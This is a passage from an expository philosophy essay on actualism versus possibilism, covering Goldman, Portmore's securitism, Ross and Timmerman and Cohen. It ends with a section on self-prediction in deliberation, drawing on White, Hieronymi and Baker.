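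Contextualists also have to give up the rule that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. On their view, the murderer ought to kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow, but it is not true that he ought to kill nobody today. Goldman mentions a related difficulty in a footnote. Her principles also give inconsistent prescriptions if a long act, such as going to the office and voting, can count as a single act. She says the rule that contextualists give up deserves extreme scepticism, but she would rather keep her principles consistent by applying them only to acts of a certain size, and she puts off explaining how.

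### The man who ought to gamble

Making duties relative to options causes a further problem, which philosophers call the lumping problem. The encyclopedia describes a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. Going to work is best, because he would get something useful done and hurt nobody, and killing is worst. But if he did not gamble, he would kill someone rather than go to work.

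According to Jackson and Pargetter, whether someone ought to do something depends on how it compares with what the person would do instead. The alternative to gambling is "not gambling", which includes both going to work and killing. He would kill if he didn't gamble, and gambling is better than killing, so he ought to gamble. This is hard even for an actualist to accept, because going to work would turn out better than gambling.

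Jackson and Pargetter can reply that the man also ought to go to work, since this is best when all three options are considered. Ralph Wedgwood, who pressed the objection in 2009, thinks that all three should be considered even when the question is only about gambling. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* dismisses this as a dispute about words. Everyone agrees that gambling is better than what the man would otherwise do and that going to work is better still. They disagree only about which of these comparisons the English question "Ought he to gamble?" is about.

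That seems right, but a man who asks for advice and hears that he ought to gamble will reasonably think that gambling is the best thing he can do. Telling him that gambling is better than killing would give him the same information without misleading him. Goldman and Sobel avoid the problem by comparing every specific act open to the man at the moment, and on their versions he ought to go to work.

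### Using a bad character as an excuse

Possibilists object that all these versions let people escape duties by being bad. On these versions, Procrastinate has no duty to agree to the review, because she is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague in the same position would have one. Contextualists can answer that she still ought to agree and write the review, but Goldman and Sobel can't. Goldman spends several pages on the problem.

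She imagines that she has promised to return her students' papers by Wednesday. Late on Tuesday she must choose whether to carry home the ungraded papers or some books. If she took the papers, their poor quality would discourage her and she would watch television instead of grading them. If she took the books, she would spend a productive evening on research. Her principles imply that she ought to take the books, and therefore that, as of Tuesday, it would be wrong to return the papers on Wednesday. Yet she seems to have an obligation to return them.

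Goldman agrees that she does, but thinks that one can have an obligation in the strict sense even when one ought not to fulfil it. A security guard has an obligation to check the back entrance at eleven, even if a burglar is at the front entrance and the guard ought to go there instead. So her promise still binds her, though she ought to take the books.

The excuse looks worse if she would leave the papers ungraded because she has already decided not to grade them. Goldman answers by treating decisions as steps too. If deciding now to grade the papers would lead her to grade them, she ought to make that decision, take the papers home and grade them. If she makes the wrong decision, she ought to change her mind at the next opportunity. Taking the books becomes right only when no further decision would make a difference. Goldman leaves the details for later, and her 1978 view and the securitists'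 views develop the idea.

This matters for the murderer because the usual description of him doesn't specify whether he would keep a resolution made today. If he could resolve today to kill nobody and would keep that resolution, then on Goldman's extended principles he ought to make it, and he has no duty to kill anyone. The actualist verdict is shocking only if no resolution of his would last until tomorrow. In that case he resembles someone who knows he will be dangerous in the morning more than a man planning a murder. In the encyclopedia's description, however, he would still kill the ten freely.

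Goldman's principles also require people to improve their characters when they can. A high school student from a very conservative small town doubts the values she grew up with, but can't change them just by deciding to. If attending a large liberal university would change them for the better and improve how she acts later in life, she ought to go there instead of to the small religious college her parents prefer. A person's flaws count as fixed only until the person can do something about them. Taking the books home does not make Goldman a conscientious teacher, because character also includes what a person would do in situations that never arise. Someone can therefore do everything she ought and still have a bad character.

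### The robber in the pawnshop

The murderer also illustrates the complaint that actualists approve of terrible acts the agent could easily avoid. Goldman discusses a very similar case, which came from a colleague and the editors of the journal that published her paper. Smith is holding up an old woman's pawnshop when a family of six comes in. Unless he murders the woman at once, she will call for help, the family will respond, and Smith, being vicious and desperate, will murder all six.

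Goldman first shows that an actualist doesn't have to tell Smith to murder the woman. Her principles specify how later acts bear on an earlier one, but not how bad each act is. An actualist could hold that a murder committed now is infinitely bad and a future murder only finitely bad. Then preventing future murders, however many, would not justify committing one now. She concedes that this may seem artificial. It does, because the only apparent reason to rank murders by date is to get the right answer about Smith.

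In any case, she doesn't think the verdict needs avoiding. She says the case is hard, but that murdering the woman seems the best resolution of the facts as given. People who disagree may be thinking of what Smith ought to do given what he knows. He would be certain of committing one murder now but could only expect to commit the others, so killing her might be wrong on his evidence even if it would be right given all the facts.

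I would put less weight on this than Goldman does.

If sparing the woman would lead to six murders with probability p, the expected number of deaths is 6p, which exceeds one when p is above one in six. So an actualist who simply compares expected deaths would tell Smith to kill her even in some cases where he would probably leave the family alone. Uncertainty makes the verdict more disturbing, unless a murder now counts for more than a likely murder later.

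Goldman's best argument compares killing the woman with a smaller wrong. Few people would object if Smith knocked her unconscious to stop himself from murdering the family. But if preventing six murders is a reason to knock her out, Goldman asks, why is it no reason at all to kill her? A possibilist can answer with conditional duties. Smith ought to put down his weapon and leave, but *given that he will otherwise murder the family*, he ought to knock the woman out. This accounts for the intuition that knocking her out is acceptable, but the possibilist must still say whether Smith also has a conditional duty to murder her.

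### Blaming someone who did what she ought

Even people who accept these verdicts will want to blame the murderer. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) explain why this is difficult. Very plausibly, people are blameless for an act if it was permissible given their evidence and they did it for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. Suppose Tammy, who likes to torture animals, has caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never torture anything again. But if she let it go, she would later catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortured it for five minutes now, she would leave it alone afterward. She knows this and wants to avoid wrongdoing, so she tortures it for five minutes. It seems actualists must call her blameless. If she finds the torture horrifying today but would have enjoyed it later, they may even have to praise her for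 her sacrifice.

In a less violent example, Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet instead. Nothing she can do today would ensure that she saves them. So she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. It is hard to believe that buying the tablet a day early frees her from blame.

One solution is contextualist actualism. On this view, Tammy violates a duty, relative to everything she could do over her life, never to torture the cat, and Gabi violates a duty to keep the money and save the three people. But Timmerman and Swenson expect many actualists to dislike this solution, because it ties blame to the same lifelong duty that possibilists believe in and leaves Tammy with two incompatible duties and no ranking between them. Jackson replied in 2014 that she should act on the duty about her immediate options, since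 she can't now ensure that she will fulfill the other. Timmerman and Swenson object that she would violate a duty by following this advice.

Their other solution is to trace the blame back to something earlier. Daisy has promised to attend a relative's birthday party on Saturday but would rather play golf. On Friday she takes a drug that makes her forget the promise, and on Saturday she plays golf. Many philosophers think she is to blame for missing the party, even though she didn't know on Saturday that she was doing anything wrong, because she is to blame for taking the drug. Similarly, if Gabi became selfish through years of selfish choices, she is to blame for being someone who would let three people die, and therefore for buying the tablet today. If she had no part in becoming selfish, actualists have to say that she is not to blame. Timmerman and Swenson admit that this is somewhat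 counterintuitive, but find it much easier to accept than excusing a Gabi who made herself selfish.

Blame for outcomes needs separate treatment. John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save her, and is too lazy to try. Suppose that, unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached her. He is to blame for not trying, but apparently not for her death. Now suppose there were no sharks, but halfway out he would have remembered an appointment and turned back. In this version he does seem blameworthy for her death, although in both versions she would have died even if he had jumped in.

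To explain the difference, Timmerman and Swenson propose that people can be to blame for a bad outcome if they knew enough to be responsible for it and some series of acts would have prevented it. It must also be true that, given their beliefs, they would have had a duty to take each step once they had taken the ones before. John could have jumped in, kept swimming and saved the child, but in the case with sharks in the water, no such series existed. The proposal seems right, but it makes blame depend on what John could have done at each step, whether or not he would have done it. Timmerman and Swenson anticipate the objection that this is just a form of possibilism, and reply that each side should accommodate as many of the other's insights as it can.

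### Apathetic Andy

Possibilism also has a problem with excuses. In the encyclopedia's version of an argument by Timmerman and Swenson, Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people in rich countries ought to give much more to charity. Tomorrow he could donate his spare money. Playing and then donating would be just as good overall as reading and then donating, partly because Andy finds philosophy tedious. But if he plays tonight, he will spend the money on more games, and if he reads, he will donate it.

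Since playing belongs to one of the best plans Andy can carry out, possibilists must say that he may play, even though this will strengthen his selfishness and lose the charity its donation. Actualists say that he ought to read. So possibilism lets Andy neglect his bad character and actualism requires him to improve it, even though actualism had seemed the more indulgent view of bad character.

The version in Timmerman and Swenson's own paper is harder for possibilists because it involves no tie. Lazy Larry believes that $500 would save three lives and that he will donate it tomorrow only if he reads Singer tonight. He hates philosophy, and playing games would give his opponents a little extra pleasure, so playing and then donating is strictly the best plan. Possibilists must therefore say that he ought *not* to read, and Larry plays, telling himself that he is doing the right thing.

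A possibilist might answer that Larry will deserve plenty of blame tomorrow, when he keeps the money. But suppose he has misjudged himself and finds the willpower to donate. Then he does nothing a possibilist can call wrong, even though he spent the evening doing what he believed would lead to three deaths. If possibilists still blame him for playing, they have to decide whether to blame him if he reads, which they say he ought not to do. If they do, he has no blameless option, through no fault of his own. If they don't, he is blameless for doing wrong and blameworthy for doing right. Timmerman and Swenson think possibilists should accept that Larry is to blame either way.

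## The driver in the tunnel: which of one's own acts to take as given

Professor Procrastinate agrees today to write a review but later fails to write it. Goldman's 1978 essay, which introduced Procrastinate, also describes a driver who does two things at the same moment. This case led Goldman to revise the actualist principles she had published two years earlier.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Jones (not the faculty member of the same name) is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, but she is going to do it anyway, perhaps because she is in a hurry. If she changes lanes without accelerating, she will disrupt traffic more than if she does both. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck.

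| | Keeps her speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in her lane | Best: no disruption | Worst: she hits the truck |
| Changes lanes | Third: more disruption | Second: less disruption |

Jones is in fact going to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, accelerating would make things better, so it seems that she ought to accelerate. Suppose also that she would keep her speed whether or not she changed lanes. Then staying in her lane would be better, so it seems that she ought to stay. But if she both accelerates and stays in her lane, she will crash into the truck ahead of her.

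Each answer is correct if Jones changes only one of the things she is going to do. If she only accelerates, she moves from the third-best outcome to the second-best, and if she only stays in her lane, she moves to the best. But each answer relies on her ignoring the other. Unlike the faculty member in the previous section, who couldn't fulfil her duties together, Jones can fulfil both of hers, but she would do more harm by fulfilling both than by ignoring both.

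Goldman concluded that when we ask what someone ought to do at a particular moment, we may not take as given anything else the person is freely doing then. Jones controls both the wheel and the pedal, so we should compare all four combinations, and she ought to keep her lane and her speed. In the learning problem, an action is everything the agent does in one step, so Jones's action is a pair, a lane and a speed. The maximum in the equation for Q∗ ranges over all four pairs, and the policy π in the other equation also supplies a whole pair. Neither equation fixes half of an action to evaluate the other half, so both kinds of learner avoid the mistake.

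Portmore gives a similar case in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*. Dr. Singh can inject her patient with drug A using her right hand and drug B using her left. Both drugs together would cure his painful condition, either one alone would kill him, and with neither he would live but become incurable. She is his jilted lover and is about to give him only A. If we take it as given that she won't give him B, she ought to withhold A so that he at least survives. But she could give him both. Portmore's rule is that when we judge whether someone ought to do one thing, we should not take as given whether she will do another if she now has the same control over both.

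Portmore applies this to attitudes as well as acts. Dr. Singh has formed no intention to cure the patient, but she would form one if she responded properly to her reasons. Portmore thinks this gives her as much control over her intentions as over her hands. This is more controversial than the claim about her hands, since people don't usually form beliefs and desires at will. But if we took her murderous intention as given, we would have to advise her to leave the patient incurable when she could easily cure him.

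The opposite policy is to take everything as given except the act in question. Portmore tests this policy with a case of Jacob Ross's. A woman is about to serve her love rival a glass of arsenic solution. She could instead serve water, or she could serve drain cleaner or bleach, which would severely injure the rival but not kill her. Serving drain cleaner is better than what she will otherwise do, so on this policy she ought to serve it. By the same reasoning, she ought to serve bleach. This is the gambler's problem from the previous section, and it disappears once we notice that she can serve water just as easily.

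Even actualists never take the agent's next choice as given. Suppose Alice, from Cohen and Timmerman's wedding example, has gone to the wedding and is about to start drinking. Cohen and Timmerman point out that all sides agree she ought to stay sober, even though she would not. They disagree only about whether to take later acts as given.

### Deciding now and deciding later

Goldman's lesson is easy to apply to the driver, who has both controls in her hands. It is harder to say which later acts are under someone's control now. In 1976 Goldman used the step-by-step account of ability, on which Procrastinate can agree and write the review. According to a summary on PhilPapers, which puts much the same idea in terms of intentions, a person can do something if she could follow a schedule of intentions from now on that would lead her to do it, even if the schedule includes intentions she won't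 form until next week.

By 1978 Goldman thought this too generous. In some cases an agent would not write the review no matter what she intended today. Goldman argued that telling her today to agree and write would be pointless, because she could make no practical use of the advice. Goldman therefore switched to the narrower account, which requires that wanting now to do the later act be enough to bring it about.

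A possibilist can reply that Procrastinate *can* use the advice, by agreeing today and writing next week, although she can't carry out all of it by a single decision today. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether that makes the advice pointless. Goldman's newer account also has a difficulty, because people do not directly control what they want. Someone terrified of snakes might pick one up if he wanted to, but be unable to make himself want to.

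Under Goldman's 1978 principle, which uses the newer account, an agent ought now to carry out the best series of acts that she is now able to carry out. The series begins with a full description of what she does at the first moment. It runs only as far as an intention she could form now would take her, whereas a possibilist's plan has to run to the end of her life.

The change matters in a different version of the Procrastinate case. If this professor agreed to write the review, she would do so by deciding to make a false promise and harm the student. But she could decide now to agree and write the review, and if she made that decision, she would write it. On Goldman's 1976 principles, she ought to decline, because if she agreed, she would not write the review. On the 1978 principle, she ought to agree and write it.

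Applying the old principles to decisions instead of outward acts doesn't solve the problem. If the professor decided to agree, she would decide to agree but not write, so deciding to agree looks bad. Yet one way of deciding to agree is to decide to agree and write, which is the best thing she can do. "Decide to agree" leaves out whether she also decides to write, just as "accelerate" leaves out what Jones does with the wheel.

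### Plans an agent can secure

In his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore developed this idea into *securitism*, the view that an agent ought to follow the best plan that her present intentions would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his full definition, on which an agent can secure a plan if three conditions hold. Some intention, along with some background beliefs and desires, would lead her to carry out the plan. She is capable of having that intention and those attitudes now or immediately afterwards, and they are ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and responded to them as she should.

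The intention does not have to cover the whole plan. A new graduate student may be able to secure a doctorate even though she can't yet intend to write about an idea she has never studied. An intention she can form now is enough if it would eventually lead to the degree.

The condition on attitudes rules out some effective but irrational ways of controlling oneself. Suppose that at two o'clock, Doug would be sure to eat a healthy dinner at six, instead of pizza, only if he believed that his life depended on it. That belief would be irrational, so at two o'clock he cannot secure the healthy dinner in the required sense and has no duty to eat it.

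Securitists first identify which of the plans an agent can secure are permissible. An act is then permissible if it belongs to at least one of those plans. This keeps the principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. It also prevents the kind of conflict that had Jones driving into the back of the truck, since no plan includes both staying in her lane and changing lanes.

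Two professors are each asked to write a review. The first is about to agree without meaning to write it, but if she decided now to write it, she would stick to that decision. She can secure the review, so securitists say she ought to agree and write it. The second makes such decisions every term and drops them by the weekend. Nothing she could intend today would lead to a review, so securitists say she ought to decline. Possibilists would tell both professors to agree, and Goldman in 1976 would have told both to decline. Timmerman and Cohen describe the same division in *Actualism and Possibilism*, using the case of a woman who could go to a friend's mediocre concert and be supportive.

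Most people's resolutions are less predictable than this. In his paper on attitudes, Portmore compares *prospects*, which are probability distributions over possible outcomes, instead of assuming there is a definite fact about what would happen.

### Advice that expires

Ross objected in 2012 that securitists give some advice that no one will ever be in a position to follow. In his example, as Cohen and Timmerman summarize it, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally in June 2011 and enrol her in their school. In June 2016 she will be able to behead her firstborn child, bludgeon the child to death with an axe, or do neither. If she decided in 2016 to spare the child, she would. But no decision she makes in 2011 would last long enough to prevent the killing, because the school will have corrupted her, through no fault of her own.

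The best plan Sally can secure in 2011 includes beheading the child, which is less painful than the axe. Since securitists think every part of an obligatory plan is obligatory, they must say that Sally has a duty in 2011 to behead her child in 2016. In 2016, she will be able to secure a better plan and will then have a duty to spare the child. Ross calls such prescriptions *nonratifiable*, because they are certain to be reversed before the time of the act, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

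Securitists can reply that in 2011 Sally can't secure the child's safety, and that she should treat the parts of her future she can't secure as she would treat another person's future. This seems a reasonable way to choose what to do in 2011, but it doesn't support a duty to kill. If the Sally of 2016 is like another person, then that she will kill is a forecast about that person, and nobody has a duty to make a forecast come true.

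Ross's own view keeps the forecast without giving Sally a duty to kill her child. His basic idea is that a person ought always to do the best she can at the time, taking as given only what is not up to her then. So a calculation made at one time gives her a duty to do something only if her later intentions won't affect whether she does it. In 2011, whether Sally kills her child still depends on what she will intend in 2016, so the 2011 calculation gives her no duty to kill. The 2016 calculation gives her a duty to spare the child. Ross also holds that people are already bound by the calculations for later times, so Sally has this duty in 2011 as well.

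Cohen and Timmerman argue that the amendment fails because the 2011 calculation would still give Sally a duty to kill. But they reach this result only by assuming that the killing does not depend on anything she intends after 2011. As they describe the case, she can refrain in 2016, so the killing does depend on her later intentions. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they agree with Ross that his view gives her a duty not to kill.

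Another of their arguments against ordinary securitism uses a variation of the wedding case. If Alice goes to the wedding, she will drink, which is worth −20. If she declines, she could spend the whole evening on research, worth +15, but she would switch to video games, making the evening worth +5. The best plan she can secure now is to decline, start her research and then play games. Once she is at home, though, she ought to keep working.

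Suppose Alice is fully rational and knows all this. Cohen and Timmerman argue that she can't decide now to play games later, because she knows she will then have a decisive reason not to. So securitists either give her a duty she can't carry out or let her decide to do research as a way of carrying out a plan to play games.

A securitist could say that Alice's duty now is only to decline and start her research, and that the games are something she will do but has no duty to do. Cohen and Timmerman object that the value of declining would still depend partly on the games. That is true, but it does not seem to be a problem, since the value of declining could also depend on the weather, which Alice has no duty to change.

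None of this helps with the murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Whether he kills someone today does not depend on what he intends later, and if no resolution of his would last until tomorrow, the best plan he can secure includes killing the one. Ross's amendment removes strange duties about the distant future, but not this duty to kill.

### The excuse returns

Securitists rule out one bad excuse. The professor who is about to make a false promise can't say she has no duty to write the review because she would not write it, since she could decide now to write it and would then do so. But the professor whose decisions never last can still give this excuse, even though next week she will be able to write the review and will freely choose not to.

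In *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, Vessel (2015) objects that securitism makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. Possibilists had made the same complaint about earlier versions of actualism. Vessel also argues that securitists fail to recognize moral vice in many cases, and he proposes a possibilist variant of Portmore's theory to avoid both problems.

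Vessel also asks whether the unreliable professor's state of mind makes sense. In his version, Procrastinate sincerely intends to finish the review but knows that he won't. It is doubtful that anyone can intend to do what he knows he won't do. Portmore thinks someone irrational enough can. If Portmore is wrong, people who know their own weaknesses may be unable to form the intentions his test relies on.

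Timmerman raised a related objection in 2015, and Timmerman and Cohen restate it with the case of Gabi, who would spend her $500 on herself tomorrow instead of saving three lives. Securitists say that this would be wrong once tomorrow comes, because she could then save the three just by deciding to. But they must also say that, as of today, she is permitted to spend the money on herself tomorrow, because no intention she forms today would last.

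Suppose the three people will die painlessly if Gabi spends the money today and in agony if she spends it tomorrow. Securitism then has a worse implication, that she has a *duty* to spend it today. Timmerman and Cohen argue that no better definition of control would solve this, because whatever kind of control a theory requires, we can imagine someone who lacks it today over an act she will easily be able to do tomorrow. A securitist can still blame Gabi for having become so selfish, as actualists do, but must accept that the three people's need for the money gives her no duty today to keep it for them.

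These excuses may matter outside such examples. In *Sweatshops and Free Action*, Timmerman and Zakhem (2020) argue that actualist and possibilist assumptions are central to influential arguments in business ethics.

### Two kinds of "ought"

Timmerman and Cohen think the excuses are unavoidable for anyone who uses a single "ought" both to assess people and to advise them. On their *hybrid* view, Procrastinate morally ought to agree and practically ought to decline. They first consider simply combining possibilism with actualism, but worry that the two duties would be unrelated. Simple actualism on its own also gives conflicting instructions. They therefore limit the actualist part to what the agent can ensure by forming an intention now, and develop the view in two ways.

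In one version, an agent has two kinds of moral duty. The first depends on her actual character, and the second depends on the character she would have had if she had fulfilled all her earlier duties of the first kind. Evil Professor Smith would murder a student if he agreed to review the student's paper, so given his actual character, he ought to decline. But if he had fulfilled all his earlier duties of the first kind, he would be someone who could make sure the review got written, so he also has a duty of the second kind to agree and write it.

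This version connects the two duties, but it gives an odd result if Smith came into existence a moment ago with his bad character. He has no past failures, so his two duties are the same, and he has no duty to write the review. In the other version, the only moral duty is to carry out the best plan one can carry out step by step, and a newly created Smith still has that duty. The practical "ought" then picks out the least bad of the things he can now ensure.

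Cohen and Timmerman defend the single-duty version of the hybrid view and claim that it avoids the reversals that trouble securitists. The moral duty does avoid them, but the practical "ought", which is meant to guide Alice, apparently does not. She practically ought to follow the best plan she can now ensure, including each of its parts. So as of this afternoon, she practically ought to play video games tonight, but when tonight comes, she practically ought to keep working.

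Goldman had already distinguished primary from secondary duties in 1978. Primary duties come from her new principle, and secondary duties come from principles like her old ones, which take the agent's character as given. The professor planning a false promise has a primary duty to agree to the review and write it, and a secondary duty to decline. If the professor won't fulfil the primary duty, declining is better than violating both. This keeps the useful part of the old advice without letting the professor's bad intentions cancel the duty to write.

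Michael McKinsey (1979) allows any number of levels of duty. He ranks all the plans an agent could carry out for the rest of her life. Her primary duty is to follow the best one. If she won't, she has a secondary duty to follow the second-best, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ben, who has three buttons. Pressing none kills nobody, and pressing the first, second or third kills one, two or three people respectively. If he presses the third, he violates a primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first and a tertiary duty to press the second. If he presses nothing, the lower duties never arise.

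This captures the idea that some wrong acts are much worse than others, which a single best plan leaves out. But the number of duties Ben violates is a poor measure of how badly he acts. If we add a button that kills one person and breaks a window, he violates one more duty by pressing the third button, though he does no more harm than before.

In the encyclopedia's formulation, a duty arises at each level if the agent won't carry out any of the better plans. So when Ben presses the third button, he fulfils a fourth-level duty to press it. McKinsey also held, in a passage that Vessel quotes, that secondary duties are just as binding as primary ones. If that is true at every level, Ben has a fully binding duty to kill three people. It would be better to stop the series of duties before it reaches what he is actually going to do.

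### Whether one ought to drink a soda

The tunnel case also raises a question about how acts are described, which arises whether or not time passes between the acts. Suppose someone can drink a Coke, which would give her 5 units of pleasure, or a Pepsi, which would give her 10 units of displeasure. She can also drink nothing while smiling, worth 1, or drink nothing while frowning, worth 0. If she drank a soda, it would be the Pepsi. Should she drink a soda?

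*Omnists* judge every option directly by its own results, including loosely described ones such as "drink a soda". They say she ought to drink a Coke, which is best, but ought not to drink a soda, because she would choose the Pepsi. This conflicts with the inheritance principle, since nobody can drink a Coke without drinking a soda. *Maximalists* judge only fully specified options directly, and treat a less specific act, such as drinking a soda, as right if the best fully specified option includes it. So they say she ought to drink a soda, namely the Coke.

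The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conflict between three plausible claims. The first is that people ought to do something exactly when it is their best option. The second is the inheritance principle. The third is that doing the best thing can involve doing something that, described more loosely, would have turned out badly. Maximalists give up the first claim for loosely described acts, while omnists such as Jackson and Pargetter give up the inheritance principle.

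Maximalism seems right about the soda, because the drinker chooses the brand when she chooses the drink. So the fact that she would pick the Pepsi is not a reason to avoid soda, just as Jones's lane change is not a reason to accelerate. "You ought to drink a soda" is still bad advice if it leaves her free to pick the Pepsi, but an adviser can easily recommend the Coke specifically.

Maximalism alone does not settle what Procrastinate ought to do, because it leaves open how far into the future a fully specified option can extend. If an option can include next week's choices, even ones that no intention she forms today would bring about, her best option is to agree and write the review, as possibilists say. If it can include only what an intention formed today would bring about, the answer depends on whether an intention to write the review would last until next week.

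## Expecting to gamble away a windfall: predicting one's own choices while making them

So far philosophers have stipulated what Procrastinate would do after agreeing, but real people have to predict this themselves while they are still deciding. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White imagines a friend who has unexpectedly received a lot of money. When you ask about his plans, he says he will probably gamble it all away at the racetrack. You point out that he could save it or repair his house. He agrees that either would be better, but says he was telling you what he will do, not what he should do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

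The friend may well be right about what he will do, but the choice is still his, and he talks about it as a spectator would. White compares this to what Sartre called bad faith, a failure to take responsibility for oneself and one's actions.

White thinks people should sometimes predict their own choices, rather than only ask what the right choice would be. Suppose you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. You could be kind this time, but you probably won't be, so it seems sensible to send an email, which would at least not hurt her. The gambler's forecast would be sensible too if he used it in a similar way, for example by asking his sister to look after the money.

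### Forecasting the choice one is making

The gambler predicts the choice you are asking him about, while the caller is deciding only whether to pick up the phone and predicts what she will say later. An argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi shows why this difference matters. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay in bed. If this prediction persuades you to get up, it no longer holds, and you lose your reason for getting up. It can't be a reason to stay in bed either, since you can make it false by getting up. White accepts the argument but points out, as Levi stressed, that it doesn't apply to predictions about later choices.

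Levi also made the stronger claim that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do and at the same time predict what they will do. He defends it against Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Other philosophers, including Joyce and Hájek, think that people can assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man who always does the opposite of any prediction a machine shows him. The machine is 99% accurate when he doesn't see its predictions, but no prediction he sees can come true. Since people always see their own predictions, a man like this could never correctly predict what he will do.

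Most people are less contrary, and Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that they can be certain of a decision before they make it. Suppose a woman is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgment, so she is sure too. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. When she does come to see them that way and decides, she doesn't need to forget the prediction. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

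Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing the question "Will I adopt?" from the question "Shall I adopt?", which call for different reasons. Evidence about the woman bears on the first, and reasons for or against adopting bear on the second. However much evidence she has, she still has to decide, and the evidence doesn't prevent her from deciding. This seems right, and it explains the gambler's mistake. "What will you do with the money?" can mean either question, and he answers the first as if that also settled the second.

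Berislav Marušić objects to predicting later choices as well. He argues that if it is up to you how you speak to your mother, you should settle the matter by deciding to be kind. If you consult the evidence instead, you treat your conduct as not up to you, which he calls "epistemic evasion". In a later chapter, *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the general problem as how to consider evidence without turning a decision into an estimate.

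White replies that the caller isn't denying her responsibility. She only thinks that she can't settle the matter *today*, because she would probably abandon any resolution once she was on the phone. If she did call and say something cruel, she would still have chosen to say it. White agrees that being unable to rely on one's own resolutions is a defect, but the caller has this defect whether or not she takes account of it.

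### Coping with a fault and giving in to it

Still, White thinks there are limits to how people may use such forecasts. Pierre has just heard a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will make him popular. A betrayal that brings some benefit may be better than one that brings none. Yet Pierre seems to be giving in to his fault rather than coping with it, and White thinks this would be true even if he told the secret to cheer someone up.

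White's test for such cases compares three courses of action, which for the translator are accepting the clinic's leaflet and finishing it, accepting it without finishing, and declining it. Suppose that accepting would use up her weekend whether or not she finished. A free weekend is then a reason to prefer declining to both of the other options. If she could count on herself to finish, the patients' need for a good translation would outweigh that reason, and White holds that she can't appeal to the free weekend just because she expects to fail. She may, however, consider that the patients would get some translation if she declined and none if she failed, because this doesn't count against finishing. She may decline only if reasons of this second kind are enough by themselves to justify it.

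Pierre fails the test because his wish to be popular was never a good enough reason to betray his friend. He would pass if he told the secret now to limit the harm, expecting that he would otherwise blurt it out later in a far more damaging way. Hieronymi accepts both verdicts but explains them slightly differently. White objects to Pierre's treating his own disloyalty as an advantage, whereas Hieronymi objects that he avoids a bad decision later by acting now on the same reasons that would make it bad.

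Schwenkler and Bierson argue in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* that White's test excludes too much. In one of their cases, a billionaire will make a massive gift to charity if you train for a marathon and complete it, but registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. Suppose running the marathon would be best, but you would probably give up training. On White's test, the recital can't count at all in favor of turning the offer down, which is hard to believe.

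Their own explanation of Pierre's case draws on Elizabeth Anscombe. She thought that promises, rules and rights limit what we may consider, rather than adding further costs and benefits to weigh. Pierre's duty to his friend excludes popularity as a reason for telling the secret, however likely he is to tell it later. If his friend had merely bet him $20 that he couldn't keep a harmless secret, Pierre could reasonably decide to lose the bet at a good moment.

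On this view, Procrastinate may take her unreliability into account before she accepts the review. Once she has accepted, she can't drop it for a more interesting project, even one she is more likely to finish. This fits ordinary promising well, and it makes the values of 10, 6 and 0 a better guide for a translator who has made no promise than for one who has. But Schwenkler and Bierson would let a gambling addict protect his family's savings by breaking a promise to attend a party in a casino, so we still need to know which reasons a promise excludes.

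### One's later self as another person

Schwenkler and Bierson also think that we should treat our own weaknesses as we treat other people's. Someone who would hesitate to hire a coward as a firefighter should also hesitate to take the job if they are a coward themselves. Louise (2009), in *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, likewise argues that predictions of wrongdoing affect what a person ought to do, and that under certain conditions people may use such predictions about themselves when they deliberate. But she finds a significant tension between agency and prediction.

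Baker's *Knowing Yourself* adapts one of Louise's cases to show how strong this tension can be. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is afraid of spiders, but she could still hold on. If she tried, she would eventually choose to run, and everyone would die. If she sounded the alarm instead, half of her co-workers would survive. Sounding the alarm looks sensible, but Sarah can hardly justify letting half of them die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

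If someone else were going to let go of the lever, Sarah could sound the alarm without doing anything wrong. Baker thinks our common-sense beliefs contradict each other here. We believe people should avoid situations in which they would freely do wrong. We also believe that a wrong act doesn't become right just because the person would otherwise freely do something worse.

One way out is to say that Sarah's later self is another person, an idea Baker draws from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Sarah could then plan around the woman who will run away as she would plan around a cowardly colleague. But looking after one's own future would then mean looking after someone else, and Baker thinks we judge the two differently. We readily accept the lesser evil when only our own interests are at stake, but it troubles us more when other people's are.

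Baker prefers a view he traces to Plato, on which the real agent is the reasoning part of a person, which has to manage fears and tempers it doesn't fully control. Self-control is then an imperfect skill, like hitting a bull's-eye. Strictly speaking, Sarah is free only to *try* to hold the lever, with some chance of success. This makes sounding the alarm easy to defend, but it does so by treating much ordinary weakness as something that overpowers us. Baker admits that we would have to revise our views about when people are responsible, but suggests that blame would still be useful because it encourages people to improve their self-control.

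### The chance of finishing

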